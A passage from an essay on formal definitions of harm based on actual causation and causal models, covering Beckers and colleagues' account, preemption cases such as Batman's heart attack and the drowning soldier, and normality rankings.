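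Hanser also objected that comparative accounts consider only the gap between two levels of well-being. If two people suffer equal losses, but one stays well off while the other falls below an important threshold, the second seems to suffer the greater harm. Northcott replied that if so, the losses were not really equal, and we need a better measure of well-being. H1 instead takes the absolute level into account, because a loss that leaves someone at or above d is not a harm. But this can exclude too much. In another of Hanser's examples, an injury reduces a Nobel prize winner's intellectual ability from exceptional to very good. To count this as a harm, we must set d by what was normal for that person rather than for people in general.

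The closest predecessor of the new definition is one the philosopher Thomas Bontly published in 2016. It says that an event harms a person if the event, rather than a contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first state than in the second. H2 formalizes this by replacing states of affairs with outcomes, "worse off" with lower utility, and "causes", which Bontly leaves undefined, with Halpern's definition of causation. Bontly's definition has no counterpart to H1.

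Bontly wanted to solve the non-identity problem, which concerns people who owe their existence to the choice that seems to wrong them. *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* (Carlson and Johansson, 2019) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which leads to a catastrophe that kills thousands two hundred years later. None of the victims would have existed under the safe policy, and their lives are worth living overall, so the choice does not seem to have made them worse off. Bontly argued that the risky policy harmed them, because it caused the catastrophe rather than its absence, and they would have been better off without the catastrophe. He also argued that the policy did not benefit them. Carlson and Johansson reply that if the first argument works, so does a parallel argument that the policy did benefit them. It caused one of the victims,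 Mike, to own a sailboat rather than not, and he would have been worse off without the sailboat.

Both arguments change the comparison partway through. Under the safe policy, there is no catastrophe and no Mike, but the happier life in Bontly's comparison is one in which Mike exists without the catastrophe. H2 prevents this change by using the same complete outcome, o′, for both the causal claim and the comparison of utilities. Under the safe policy, o′ is that Mike never exists. The model must then give that outcome a utility, whereas Bontly assumes that people have no level of well-being, not even zero, where they never exist. H2 prevents the change only if O includes Mike's existence. If his existence had its own variable, we could hold it fixed while switching policies, and the risky policy would count as harming him.

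### Why causing a bad outcome is not enough

A simpler definition would keep H1 and drop the contrast, so that an event harms a person whenever it causes an outcome below the default. Beckers and colleagues reject this because the default is not always achievable. For some diseases, surgery brings temporary relief at best, and the patient dies if it fails. The default for these patients, as for everyone, is to be alive and healthy. Even a successful operation causes an outcome below that default, so the simpler definition would count it as a harm. Under H2 it is not a harm, because temporary relief was the best possible outcome.

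Lowering the default for patients with incurable diseases would not save the simpler definition in cases where a full cure is available. Beckers and colleagues take one such case from Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg. Barney has a painful disease and can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He believes that A alone will cure him completely and that both together will cure him only partly, so he takes A and skips B. In fact, A alone cures him only partly, and both would have cured him completely. Without A, nothing he did later would have helped.

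Let A and B be 1 if Barney takes the corresponding pill and 0 if he does not. The outcome O is 2 for a full cure (A = 1 and B = 1), 1 for a partial cure (A = 1 and B = 0), and 0 otherwise. Barney would take B only if he had not taken A, so the equation for B is B = ¬A. In the actual context A = 1, so B = 0 and O = 1.

Suppose that a full cure, a partial cure and no cure have utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and that the default is a full cure, so d = 1. H1 holds because ½ is less than 1. The table below shows whether each of Barney's two decisions meets H2.

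| Decision | Alternative | Held fixed | Resulting outcome | Better than a partial cure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking A | A = 0 | Nothing (B becomes 1) | O = 0 | No |
| Taking A | A = 0 | B = 0 | O = 0 | No |
| Skipping B | B = 1 | Nothing (A stays 1) | O = 2 | Yes |
| Skipping B | B = 1 | A = 1 | O = 2 | Yes |

Taking A fails H2, so it did not harm Barney. Under the simpler definition, it would count as a harm even though A is the only thing that helped him, because taking A is a but-for cause of the partial cure, whose utility is below the default.

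Carlson, Johansson and Risberg present the case as a problem for contrastive accounts like Bontly's as well. They assume that the possible world most similar to the one in which Barney takes one pill is the one in which he takes both, so they compare his partial cure with a full one. But Barney would not have been fully cured if he had not taken A. Beckers and colleagues avoid this comparison by intervening on A to find the alternative outcome, without asking which worlds are most similar.

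The paper does not test the decision to skip B, but that decision satisfies both conditions. Setting B to 1 overrides the equation B = ¬A. A stays unchanged because it comes before B, and Barney is fully cured. Skipping B therefore harmed him, and the harm is strict because taking B would in fact have led to the full cure. If the default were only a partial cure, H1 would fail and skipping B would have been a missed benefit rather than a harm.

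Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, so even a forest fire can harm people. In this sense, Barney harmed himself even though he was following what he believed was the best plan. His mistake about the pills may excuse him, but it doesn't make the omission harmless.

We can also test the plan of taking A and skipping B. Changing the plan to "take both" leads to a full cure, so the plan satisfies AC2. But skipping B satisfies AC2 by itself, so the plan fails AC3 and is not a cause of the partial cure. The definition therefore attributes the harm to skipping B alone.

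## Preemption and overdetermination

Unlike the verdicts on Barney's two decisions, the verdict in Bradley's case of the heart attack and the cannonball depends on holding variables fixed.

### Batman's heart attack

To model Batman's death from a heart attack, a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, Beckers and colleagues use five variables, each of which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

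- *H*: Batman has a heart attack;
- *C*: the cannonball hits him;
- *S*: the heart attack stops his heart;
- *K*: the cannonball kills him;
- *D*: Batman dies.

In the actual context *H* = 1 and *C* = 1. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are:

*S* = *H*

*K* = *C* ∧ ¬*S*

*D* = *S* ∨ *K*

The equation for *K* captures the order of events, since the cannonball can kill Batman only if his heart is still beating when it arrives. Solving the equations in order gives *S* = 1, *K* = 0 and *D* = 1, where *D* is the outcome variable. Suppose that being alive has utility 1, being dead has utility 0, and the default is being alive.

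For the but-for test, we set *H* to 0, which gives *S* = 0, *K* = 1 and *D* = 1. Batman still dies, so there is no harm under the counterfactual test. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, so we may hold *K* at 0. Setting *H* to 0 then gives *S* = 0 and *D* = 0, and Batman lives. The heart attack, rather than its absence, therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. H1 holds because being dead is below the default, and H2 holds because being alive is better. The harm is also strict, because removing the heart attack with nothing held fixed leaves Batman dead, which is no worse than what actually happened.

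The cannonball did not harm him. If we set *C* to 0, his heart has still stopped, and he is dead under every choice of witness. A cruder test that counted every lethal threat as a harm would include the heart attack, but it would also include the cannonball, even though he was already dead when it hit him.

The case of the drone that bombs the refugee camp has the same structure. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees and remove the bombing, the refugees survive, so the drone harmed them. An expected utility calculation cannot identify this harm because it holds nothing fixed.

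### What justifies the extra variables

Whether the heart attack counts as a harm depends on how much detail the model contains. If we delete *S* and *K*, the only equation left is *D* = *H* ∨ *C*. Batman then dies even without the heart attack, because the only variable left to hold fixed is *C*, and its actual value, 1, is enough for his death. The heart attack is no longer a cause of his death and no longer harms him. He survives only if both the heart attack and the cannonball are removed, so the cause is now the pair, and the cannonball is only part of what harms him.

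Deleting the variables one at a time shows that *K* does the work.

| Variables kept between cause and death | Equations | Did the heart attack by itself harm Batman? |
|---|---|---|
| *S* and *K* | *S* = *H*; *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*S*; *D* = *S* ∨ *K* | Yes |
| *K* only | *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*H*; *D* = *H* ∨ *K* | Yes |
| *S* only | *S* = *H*; *D* = *S* ∨ *C* | No |
| Neither | *D* = *H* ∨ *C* | No |

A modeller who wanted a particular verdict could therefore get it by including or omitting *K*, but there is a good reason to include it. The equation *D* = *H* ∨ *C* treats the heart attack and the cannonball alike, and both variables have the value 1, so no definition that uses only the equations and the values could tell the two events apart. The same equation would also fit a story in which the heart attack and the cannonball strike at the same instant and each is enough to kill. People judge the two stories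 differently. Including *K* gives the stories different equations, because *K* = *C* in the simultaneous version, so the model can represent the difference people respond to.

A critic could reply that *K* assumes the answer, because whoever writes "the cannonball did not kill him" has already decided what caused the death. *K* and *D* also break McDonald's rule that different variables must stand for logically independent things, since "the cannonball kills Batman" entails "Batman dies".

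A better choice of variable solves both problems. Let *K* be 1 if Batman bleeds heavily from the cannonball wound. A body whose heart has stopped does not bleed heavily, so the equation *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*S* is still reasonable. Heavy bleeding does not entail death, and without any theory of causation, a pathologist could establish that Batman did not bleed heavily.

Richens and colleagues question whether the definition permits such variables, because it forbids intervening on parts of the outcome. *S* and *K* are also results of the heart attack. If they were part of the outcome, nothing would be left to hold fixed.

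What counts as part of the outcome depends on what Batman cares about. If he cares only whether he lives, *D* is the whole outcome and *K* is a step on the way to it. If he also cares how he dies, the outcome must include a variable for whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him, and we may not hold that variable fixed separately. Without the heart attack, he would then die by cannonball, and if he finds that at least as bad, H2 fails. The bleeding could still serve as a witness if it matters to him only through its effects. But then the verdict depends on distinguishing a part of the outcome from a cause of it, which is hard to do.

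Beckers and colleagues also mention representing the order of events with variables for whether Batman is alive at each moment. If these are the only new variables, removing the heart attack gives him one more millisecond of life. The heart attack is then a but-for cause of his being dead at the earlier moment, so it can be a harm even under the counterfactual test. But the lost millisecond is not what makes a fatal heart attack bad for someone. The model again needs something like *K* to compare his death with a life that continues.

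### Two attackers

Suppose two attackers shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Let *A*₁ be 1 if the first attacker shoots, and *A*₂ be 1 if the second does. Then *D* = *A*₁ ∨ *A*₂, which has the same form as the short equation for Batman. Here, though, the symmetry matches the story, because neither shot preempted the other.

The causal verdicts are the same as in the case where either the lightning or the match was enough to start the fire. Under the modified definition, neither shot is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause, and they meet H1 and H2 if the default is being alive.

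Under the 2005 version, each shot is a cause by itself and meets H1 and H2, while the pair fails AC3. The two definitions give opposite answers on every line:

| Candidate | Harm under the modified definition? | Harm under the 2005 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| First shot | No | Yes |
| Second shot | No | Yes |
| Both shots as a pair | Yes | No |

H3 does not change any of the positive verdicts, because removing one shot leaves the victim no worse off and removing both leaves him better off.

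The modified definition's verdict is awkward for anyone who wants to use a definition of harm in court, because each attacker could say that their own shot harmed nobody. If the first bullet had arrived a second earlier and killed the victim, this would have been an ordinary case of preemption, and the first attacker would have harmed him. Because they fired simultaneously, neither attacker harmed him individually under the definition. The result is stranger still with three attackers and a victim who dies of any two wounds. Removing any two shots saves him, so each of the three overlapping pairs of shots harmed him.

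As with the forest fire, adding variables for the different ways the victim could have died can make each shot a cause by itself. But the justification for *K* in Batman's case, that it separated two different stories, does not apply here, because the models with and without the extra variables describe the same story and differ only in what counts as a cause.

The definition would work better with a small amendment, under which an event harms someone if it is part of a cause that meets H1 and H2. Each attacker would then have harmed the victim. Halpern proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition of causation is a cause under the earlier ones, so the amendment would not add any causes that the 2005 version excludes.

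Alternatively, one could accept that only the pair did the harm. Some defenders of the counterfactual test, including the philosopher Neil Feit, have independently adopted a similar view, following a suggestion of Derek Parfit's. They hold that several events can together harm someone when none does so alone. They also apply this idea to preemption, so on their view the heart attack and the cannonball together harm Batman, as in the model without *K*. The modified definition at least limits the idea to cases in which both events actually operate.

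Beckers and colleagues remark that most of their account would work with other definitions of causation. This is true of the framework, since one could put a different definition of "cause" into H2 and leave the default, the contrast and H3 as they are. It is also broadly true of their examples of harm, in which the candidate cause is always a single event. None of those examples involves two events that both operate and are each sufficient for the outcome. But when two people shoot someone, or two companies each dump enough pollutant to kill the fish, the choice of definition determines whether anyone individually did harm.

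### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues object that the definition also finds harm where there was none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer, who has a responsibility to help him if he can, stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

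Let *R* be true if the officer attempts a rescue, *S*₁ and *S*₂ be true if the first and second sharpshooters shoot, and *D* be true if the soldier dies. The equations are:

*S*₁ = *R*

*S*₂ = ¬*R*

*D* = ¬(*R* ∧ ¬*S*₁ ∧ ¬*S*₂)

The soldier survives only if there is a rescue and nobody shoots. *R* is false, so *S*₁ is false, *S*₂ is true and he dies. Let death have a utility of 0 and survival a utility of 1. The default utility must be above 0, since otherwise even the sharpshooter who killed the soldier would not have harmed him.

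If the officer had attempted a rescue, the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer's inaction fails the but-for test. But the first sharpshooter did not shoot. If we hold *S*₁ at false and make *R* true, the second sharpshooter does not shoot either, and the soldier survives. The officer's inaction therefore caused the death, and it meets H1 and H2. Richens and colleagues think the officer failed to benefit the soldier but did not harm him, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

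H3 does not help, because it requires only that the alternative would not have led to something worse. A rescue attempt would have led to the soldier's death, which is as bad as what happened, so the harm is strict. Richens and colleagues overlook this when they describe strict harm as essentially their own definition, with the largest harm over all possible default actions and a cut-off at the default utility. They reason that H3 implies H2, so witnesses no longer matter. But a tie can satisfy H3 without satisfying H2. Their own example shows the difference, because there is no harm under their definition whichever action is the default.

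If H3 required the alternative to be strictly better, the officer would no longer count as causing harm, but neither would Batman's heart attack, since Batman would have been dead either way. Beckers and colleagues point out that, apart from the role of the default, strict harm and the counterfactual test can disagree only when changing the event leaves the person's utility the same. Both cases are of this kind, and they are alike in other respects too.

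| | Batman | The soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Event under test | He has a heart attack | The officer stays on the bank |
| Route to the death | His heart stops | The second sharpshooter shoots |
| Backup that never operated | The cannonball kills him | The first sharpshooter shoots |
| Witness | *K* held at 0 | *S*₁ held at false |

The only structural difference is that the soldier would have drowned even if nobody had shot him, which makes the officer's inaction look worse. Anyone who wants to count the heart attack as a harm but not the officer's inaction must therefore appeal to something outside the equations, such as the difference between acting and standing by. Beckers and colleagues treat the case as a more complicated variant of a switch between two routes to the same death. They call it a general problem for theories of causation, mention that norms might resolve it, and set it aside.

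The verdict is not obviously wrong. Without the first sharpshooter, a rescue would have succeeded, and many people would say that an officer who neglected a duty to attempt it had harmed the soldier. If a cannonball that killed nobody does not make the heart attack harmless, it is unclear why a sharpshooter who never fired should make the officer's inaction harmless. But the officer could not have saved the soldier, and it seems odd to blame a death on his failure to do something futile. Beckers and colleagues can make this seem less odd by distinguishing harm from blame.

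Richens and colleagues also need to hold things fixed in some cases. In their example of preemption, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. They ignore Alice's effect on Eve, which amounts to holding fixed that Eve did not rob Bob, and so find that Alice harmed him. They acknowledge that ignoring the officer's effect on the first sharpshooter would likewise make the officer harmful, but say that people who ask whether he did harm do not mean to ignore that effect.

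They suggest a more uniform policy for assessing an action in isolation, which is to ignore every effect that runs through other people's actions. This gives the verdicts they want in both cases. If Eve's inaction is held fixed, Alice harmed Bob, and if both sharpshooters' actions are held fixed, the soldier dies even if the officer attempts a rescue. But the policy cannot hold in general. Hiring a killer works only through the killer's action, so the policy would count it as harmless. The policy also would not help with Batman, because his heart attack did not change what anybody else did.

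### Answers that do without causal models

Immerman proposes comparing an action with doing nothing. This works for the angry man who chokes a philosopher, because the attacker himself would have carried out the backup, so if he had done nothing, there would have been no dismemberment either. To cover events that are not actions, Immerman suggests asking what would have happened if the event had done nothing to the person, for example by not affecting them at all. But in Bradley's case, the cannonball would have killed Batman if the heart attack had not affected him, so the extended proposal still implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

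Immerman discusses a similar case in which two people from rival gangs each have orders to kill a politician. One of them kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done it. The proposal implies that the killing did not harm the politician. Immerman admits that this may seem counterintuitive, but compares it with a failed rescue, in which someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car and a car coming the other way kills her. She would have died anyway, and Immerman thinks the push neither harmed nor benefited her. He argues that it is hard to see how the killing could be a harm if the push was not.

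Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, both pushes are harms. The first car did not hit the pedestrian. If we hold that fixed and remove the push, she lives, so the push caused her death and met H1 and H2. This agrees with common judgment about the gangster but may seem harsh on the rescuer. It is easier to accept if harming someone is not always wrong.

Immerman also suggests that when several people act, we can ask whether their actions together did harm. In his example, one murderer gives a victim a toxin that causes unconsciousness, followed hours later by agony and death. A partner then stabs the unconscious victim to death. The toxin spared the victim from being awake during the stabbing, and the stabbing spared the victim from dying in agony, but the victim would have lived if neither murderer had acted. Immerman concludes that the two actions together were harmful and leaves open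 whether each was harmful individually.

A separate problem arises when one person does two things at once. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, imagine that Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so Immerman's account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick were softer and the song nicer, Brian would be better off overall than if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the kick would be harmless.

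One repair is to compare a world in which the person performs only the action in question with a world in which they do nothing. This gives the right answers about kicks and songs, but Johansson and Risberg have a counterexample. In it, two chemicals cause enormous pleasure together, but either one alone causes enormous pain. Someone who injects both gives the recipient only pleasure, yet under the repaired account each injection is a harm.

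The definition of Beckers and colleagues correctly counts the hard kick, and not the singing, as a harm. Removing the song makes things worse for Brian, so the singing fails H2, while the kick meets both conditions if the default is being left alone. But with that default, the softer kick does not count as a harm. The kick and the song together leave the victim above the default, so the kick fails H1 even though the victim would have been better off with the song alone. To count that kick as a harm, we would have to set the default as high as hearing the song without a kick, and nothing in the story entitles the victim to the song.

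Thieme revises the counterfactual test differently in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*. Thieme argues that the problems with preemption, overdetermination and choice all arise because the test judges every act by the same criterion. On Thieme's account, situations raise questions about what would be good for a person, and the revised test gives priority to the acts that bear directly on those questions, the "relevant alternatives". Like Immerman, Thieme changes the comparison instead of adding a theory of causation.

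Johansson and Risberg's own proposal, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, is that an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects their well-being. They do not analyse "adversely affects" further, and they think people understand it well enough from other contexts. For example, a stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if an equally damaging event would have happened without it. Similarly, a backup cannonball does not stop a heart attack from adversely affecting Batman.

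They deny that the proposal is circular. They argue that "harm" and "adversely affect" differ in meaning, since an ill-advised revision can adversely affect a poem but nobody can harm one. They concede that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals. Where it is unclear whether an event harmed someone, they expect it to be equally unclear whether the event adversely affected the person's well-being, and they count this as a virtue. It may be one for someone analysing the concept, but the account does not resolve the officer's case, and a drone's designer could not use it to compute harm.

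The same philosophers have also criticized accounts that define harm through causation. In *Causal Accounts of Harming*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) acknowledge that such accounts appear well equipped to deal with the main problems for the counterfactual test, but they raise objections from other cases, some of which appear in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. One objection is that harm need not involve causation. If the firing of certain nerve fibres makes Batman feel pain by constituting the pain, it seems to harm him without causing anything. In a model, the firing and the pain would not be independent variables, and an equation leading from one to the other would not describe a cause.

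In a more serious objection, Batman is ill and a hundred fans are standing in line to treat him. Each of the first ninety-nine has a pill that would raise his well-being from very low to moderately high. The last fan's pill would do the same but also tastes of strawberries, so it would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill, and clearly she does not harm him. If she had not treated him, the second fan would have, and so on down the line.

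Johansson and Risberg aim the case at accounts that depend on how well off Batman would have been in the most similar world where his level of well-being is different. In that world, they say, he gets the strawberry pill. Beckers and colleagues' definition also leads to the strawberry pill, though it does not rely on similarity. Fans 2 to 99 did not actually give Batman a pill, so we may hold that fixed. If we then remove the first fan's pill, the turn passes to the last fan and Batman ends up slightly better off, so the first fan's action meets H2.

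In the original story, the fan can still be cleared under H1, because a default of ordinary good health need not be higher than the level her pill achieves. In a second version, the pills only raise Batman's well-being from very negative to mildly negative. With good health as the default, H1 now holds, and the fan counts as harming Batman by giving him the best treatment she had. The harm is also strict, since without her the second fan would have given him an identical pill. Lowering the default to the level an ordinary pill achieves would avoid this verdict, but Beckers and colleagues keep it at good health even for patients whom nobody can cure. In the witness for this harm, ninety-eight fans are kept from acting while the last one steps in, just as in the witness against the officer, one sharpshooter was kept from shooting while the other held his fire.

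## Normality rankings and unwanted causes

A test of causation that uses only equations and actual values must give the same result for any two cases that share them. Yet people's causal judgments sometimes differ between such cases. Philosophers call this the problem of isomorphism because the cases have the same mathematical structure.

### An officer, a loyal soldier and a spy

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the problem with two soldiers who are waiting for an officer to decide whether they should shoot a possible enemy. One soldier is loyal and will do as the officer says. The other is a spy and will do the opposite. Whatever the officer decides, one of them will kill the victim. Let each variable be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

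*Loyal* = *Order*

*Spy* = ¬*Order*

*Death* = *Loyal* ∨ *Spy*

The officer's decision fails the but-for test because the victim dies either way. But the modified definition also lets us hold fixed the fact that one soldier did not shoot.

| What the officer did | Who shot | Held fixed | After changing the officer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the order | The loyal soldier | *Spy* = 0 | Nobody shoots and the victim lives |
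| Gave no order | The spy | *Loyal* = 0 | Nobody shoots and the victim lives |

So giving the order and not giving it both count as causes of the death. If the default is being alive, the officer strictly harms the victim in both versions. Beckers and colleagues find the causal verdict unproblematic when the officer gives the order but far less plausible when the officer does not. The equations cannot explain this difference, because swapping the two soldiers' labels and reversing the values of *Order* turns one version into the other.

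Preemption cases also come in troublesome pairs of this kind. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, compares two stories about poison. In one, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have poisoned it if the assassin hadn't. In the other, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only after checking that the antidote is there. The victim drinks the harmless mixture and lives.

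Let *A* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, *P* be 1 if his partner adds the poison, and *V* be 1 if the victim survives. Then *P* = *A* and *V* = *A* ∨ ¬*P*. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the survival. Most people, though not all, reject this verdict, because the antidote brought about the only threat it countered. But apart from the labels, the equations are the same as in the case of the assassin and the backup, so a definition based only on structure must count the antidote as a cause if it counts the assassin's poison as one.

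### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock's remedy is to add a ranking to the causal model. They call an assignment of values to all the internal variables a "world", and it does not have to obey the equations. The ranking records which worlds are at least as normal as which others. It affects verdicts in two ways:

- **A threshold.** A witness counts only if the world it produces is at least as normal as the actual world.
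- **A grade.** One cause is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal than the other's. People who ask for "the" cause usually want the best one.

The threshold formalizes an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional about what led to it rather than something routine. Halpern had proposed such a threshold in 2008, but he gave every world a numerical rank, so any two worlds could be compared. In the later version, some worlds can't be compared, and a world that can't be compared with the actual one fails the threshold.

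Halpern and Hitchcock start from what is typical for each variable to rank worlds. One world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none have less typical values. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically follow their equations unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

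The ranking can explain why the friend who promised to water the plants harmed their owner and the Queen did not. If the model has a variable for each of them, both omissions are but-for causes of the plants' death. The default utility does not distinguish them, because it concerns the owner's loss, which is the same in both cases. But a world in which the friend keeps the promise is at least as normal as the actual one, while a world in which the Queen waters the plants is not.

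Philosophers who agree on the equations still disagree about omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock represent this as a disagreement about the normality ranking. Someone who thinks omissions are never causes can rank not acting as more normal than acting. Someone who thinks omissions are always causes can rank the two equally, but must then accept that every neighbour who failed to water the plants counts as a cause. A third position gives omissions a lesser causal status, which grades of causation can express.

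The grades also capture part of a legal doctrine. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as more typical than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as more typical than malice. If Bob was careless, a world without Anne's negligence is more normal than one without his carelessness, so her negligence is the better cause. If he was malicious, his malice is the better cause. However, Anne's negligence still passes the threshold in that case, so the ranking counts it as a worse cause, while the law doesn't count it as a cause.

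### Which norms count

"Normal" can describe what usually happens, which is a statistical norm, or what people ought to do, which is a moral norm. Laws and workplace policies also prescribe behavior. A functional norm concerns how something, such as a heart or a car engine, is supposed to work. A heart attack violates a functional norm but not a moral one, so a ranking based only on morality could not apply to the Batman example.

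Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately allow all these norms into one ranking. They think people substitute one for another, sometimes with bad results, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) points out that Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish statistical from normative judgments informally in their examples, but their formal ranking covers both.

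The norms can conflict. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood raised the case of a homeowner who asks a neighbour known to be unreliable to water the flowers. The neighbour ought to water them, but nobody expects it. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame this neighbour as much as a reliable one but would be less inclined to call the neglect a cause of the damage, because they would assign some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing badly.

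### Adding the ranking to the definition of harm

Beckers and colleagues leave the problem of unwanted causes to the theory of causation, so their published definition of harm contains no normality ranking. Under that definition, the officer who says nothing harms the victim.

Suppose we add the threshold to H2, so that a witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose also that people typically don't order killings or shoot anyone. If the officer gave the order, the witness world has no order and no shots, which is more normal than what happened, so the order still harmed the victim. If the officer gave no order, the witness world has an order but no shots, while the actual world has a shot but no order. Each world is more typical in one respect, so they are incomparable and the witness fails. The officer's silence then no longer counts as a harm, which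 is what most people would say.

The officer who stands beside the drowning soldier is harder to clear of harm. The witness for his causing the harm is a world in which he attempts a rescue and neither sharpshooter fires. Richens and colleagues stipulate that he has a responsibility to help if he can, so attempting a rescue is more normal, and so is not being shot. The witness therefore passes the normality test, and the definition still implies that the officer harmed the soldier. We could clear him by treating rescues under fire as statistically rare, but then his duty would have no effect on the ranking.

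The obvious objection to this witness is that it breaks an equation. The first sharpshooter fires whenever there is a rescue, but in the witness world there is a rescue and he does not fire. If we count a broken equation as an abnormality in its own right, the witness world is more normal than the actual world in some respects and less normal in another. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the officer did no harm.

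But the witness for Batman's heart attack also violates an equation, because in that world a cannonball hits a living man and fails to kill him. The same rule makes that world incomparable with the actual one, which implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman. So the rule that clears the officer gives the wrong result in the case that led Beckers and colleagues to use actual causation.

Comparing how badly each equation is violated does not help either. A gunman holding his fire is unusual, but a man surviving a direct hit from a cannonball is nearly impossible, so the heart attack has, if anything, the more abnormal witness.

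Halpern and Hitchcock faced the same difficulty with the bodyguards. If worlds are ranked only by the values of their variables, a world with the poison but no antidote is more normal than the actual world, which has both, so the antidote would still count as a cause. To avoid this, they also rank how the second bodyguard's action could depend on the first's. It is most typical for him never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. The witness fails because it requires him to add poison regardless. They admit that their treatment of the assassin also makes an exception to the assumption that variables typically obey their equations. But there the exception is a backup who poisons no one, which they consider an improvement on the actual arrangement.

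This method still counts both disputed cases as harms. A sharpshooter who never fires is more normal than one who fires at rescuers, and a cannonball that kills nobody is more normal than one that kills anyone still alive. The method gives the right result in the bodyguard case because the witness there requires a threat to become worse, whereas the witnesses in the other two cases require a threat to disappear.

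The threshold also rules out some harms that result from ordinary conduct. Suppose a canteen serves its usual lunch, and a guest with an allergy that nobody knew about dies. A world in which the canteen serves no lunch is less normal than the actual one, so the lunch did not cause the death or harm the guest, and the allergy is the only cause. A reviewer of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper worried more generally that a typical event could never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is reasonable for actual causation to be selective. But Beckers and colleagues want harm to be morally neutral, so the canteen's innocence is a reason not to blame it, but not a reason to deny that its food harmed the guest.

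### Ranking contexts instead of worlds

In a 2016 book, Halpern offered an alternative that ranks contexts. The equations determine everything that a context leaves open, so no context leads to a world that breaks an equation. Roughly, the most normal context that would produce the witness's values and the changed outcome without any intervention must be at least as normal as the most normal context that would produce the corresponding actual values. Halpern and Hitchcock had come close to this idea by adding a variable for whether the second bodyguard's intentions were benign, deceitful or murderous, which let them count the murderous intention as abnormal rather than a broken equation.

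The rule seems at first to solve the problem. In the model of Batman's death, the context determines whether he has a heart attack and whether the cannonball hits him. In the witness, he has no heart attack, the cannonball does not kill him, and he lives. A context with no heart attack and no cannonball hit produces these values and is more normal than any context with a heart attack, so the heart attack still harmed him. In the witness for the other case, the drowning soldier is rescued and the first sharpshooter does not fire during the rescue. But in the model of Richens and colleagues, the first sharpshooter fires in every context that contains a rescue. No context produces the witness's values, so the officer did no harm.

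However, this difference comes from how the models represent the threats. The cannonball has its own variable, so there is a context without it. The first sharpshooter's presence is built into the equation *S*₁ = *R*, so he is present in every context. Suppose we add a background variable *G*, which is 1 if he is at his post, and write *S*₁ = *R* ∧ *G*. In one context of the new model, the officer attempts the rescue and the post is empty. Given the officer's duty, that context is at least as normal as one in which he stands by, so the officer now counts as harming the soldier.

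We can also reverse the verdict on Batman by dropping *C* and treating the cannonball's arrival as a fixed fact. The equation *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*S* then becomes *K* = ¬*S*, so the cannonball kills him in every context without a heart attack. No context supports the witness, so the heart attack did not harm him.

| What the ranking compares | Did the heart attack harm Batman? | Did the officer on the bank harm the soldier? |
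|---|---|---|
| Worlds, by the values of their variables | Yes | Yes |
| Worlds, with broken equations counted as abnormal | No | No |
| Contexts, using the models as first written | Yes | No |
| Contexts, with *G* added for the first sharpshooter | Yes | Yes |
| Contexts, with the cannonball built into the equation | No | No |

The last two rows treat the threats consistently, while the only row with the popular combination of verdicts includes a variable for the cannonball but not for the sharpshooter. Nothing in the stories requires this difference, though someone might defend it by saying that the sharpshooter's presence is a settled feature of the situation and the cannonball is an accident. A modeller could also choose it because they had already decided to clear the officer.

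Ranking contexts works better for the two soldiers, provided the model has a background variable for each soldier's loyalty. If the officer gave the order, the witness is a world where he gives no order and the spy does not shoot, which happens if both soldiers are loyal. If the officer gave no order, the witness is a world where he gives one, the loyal soldier does not carry it out, and the victim survives. That happens only if both soldiers are spies, which is less normal than one spy. Giving the order therefore counts as a harm, but giving no order does not.

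### Experiments on norms and causal judgment

The case for including normality in a theory of causation rests partly on experiments. In the best known, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) asked people about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both take them. One day, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pen.

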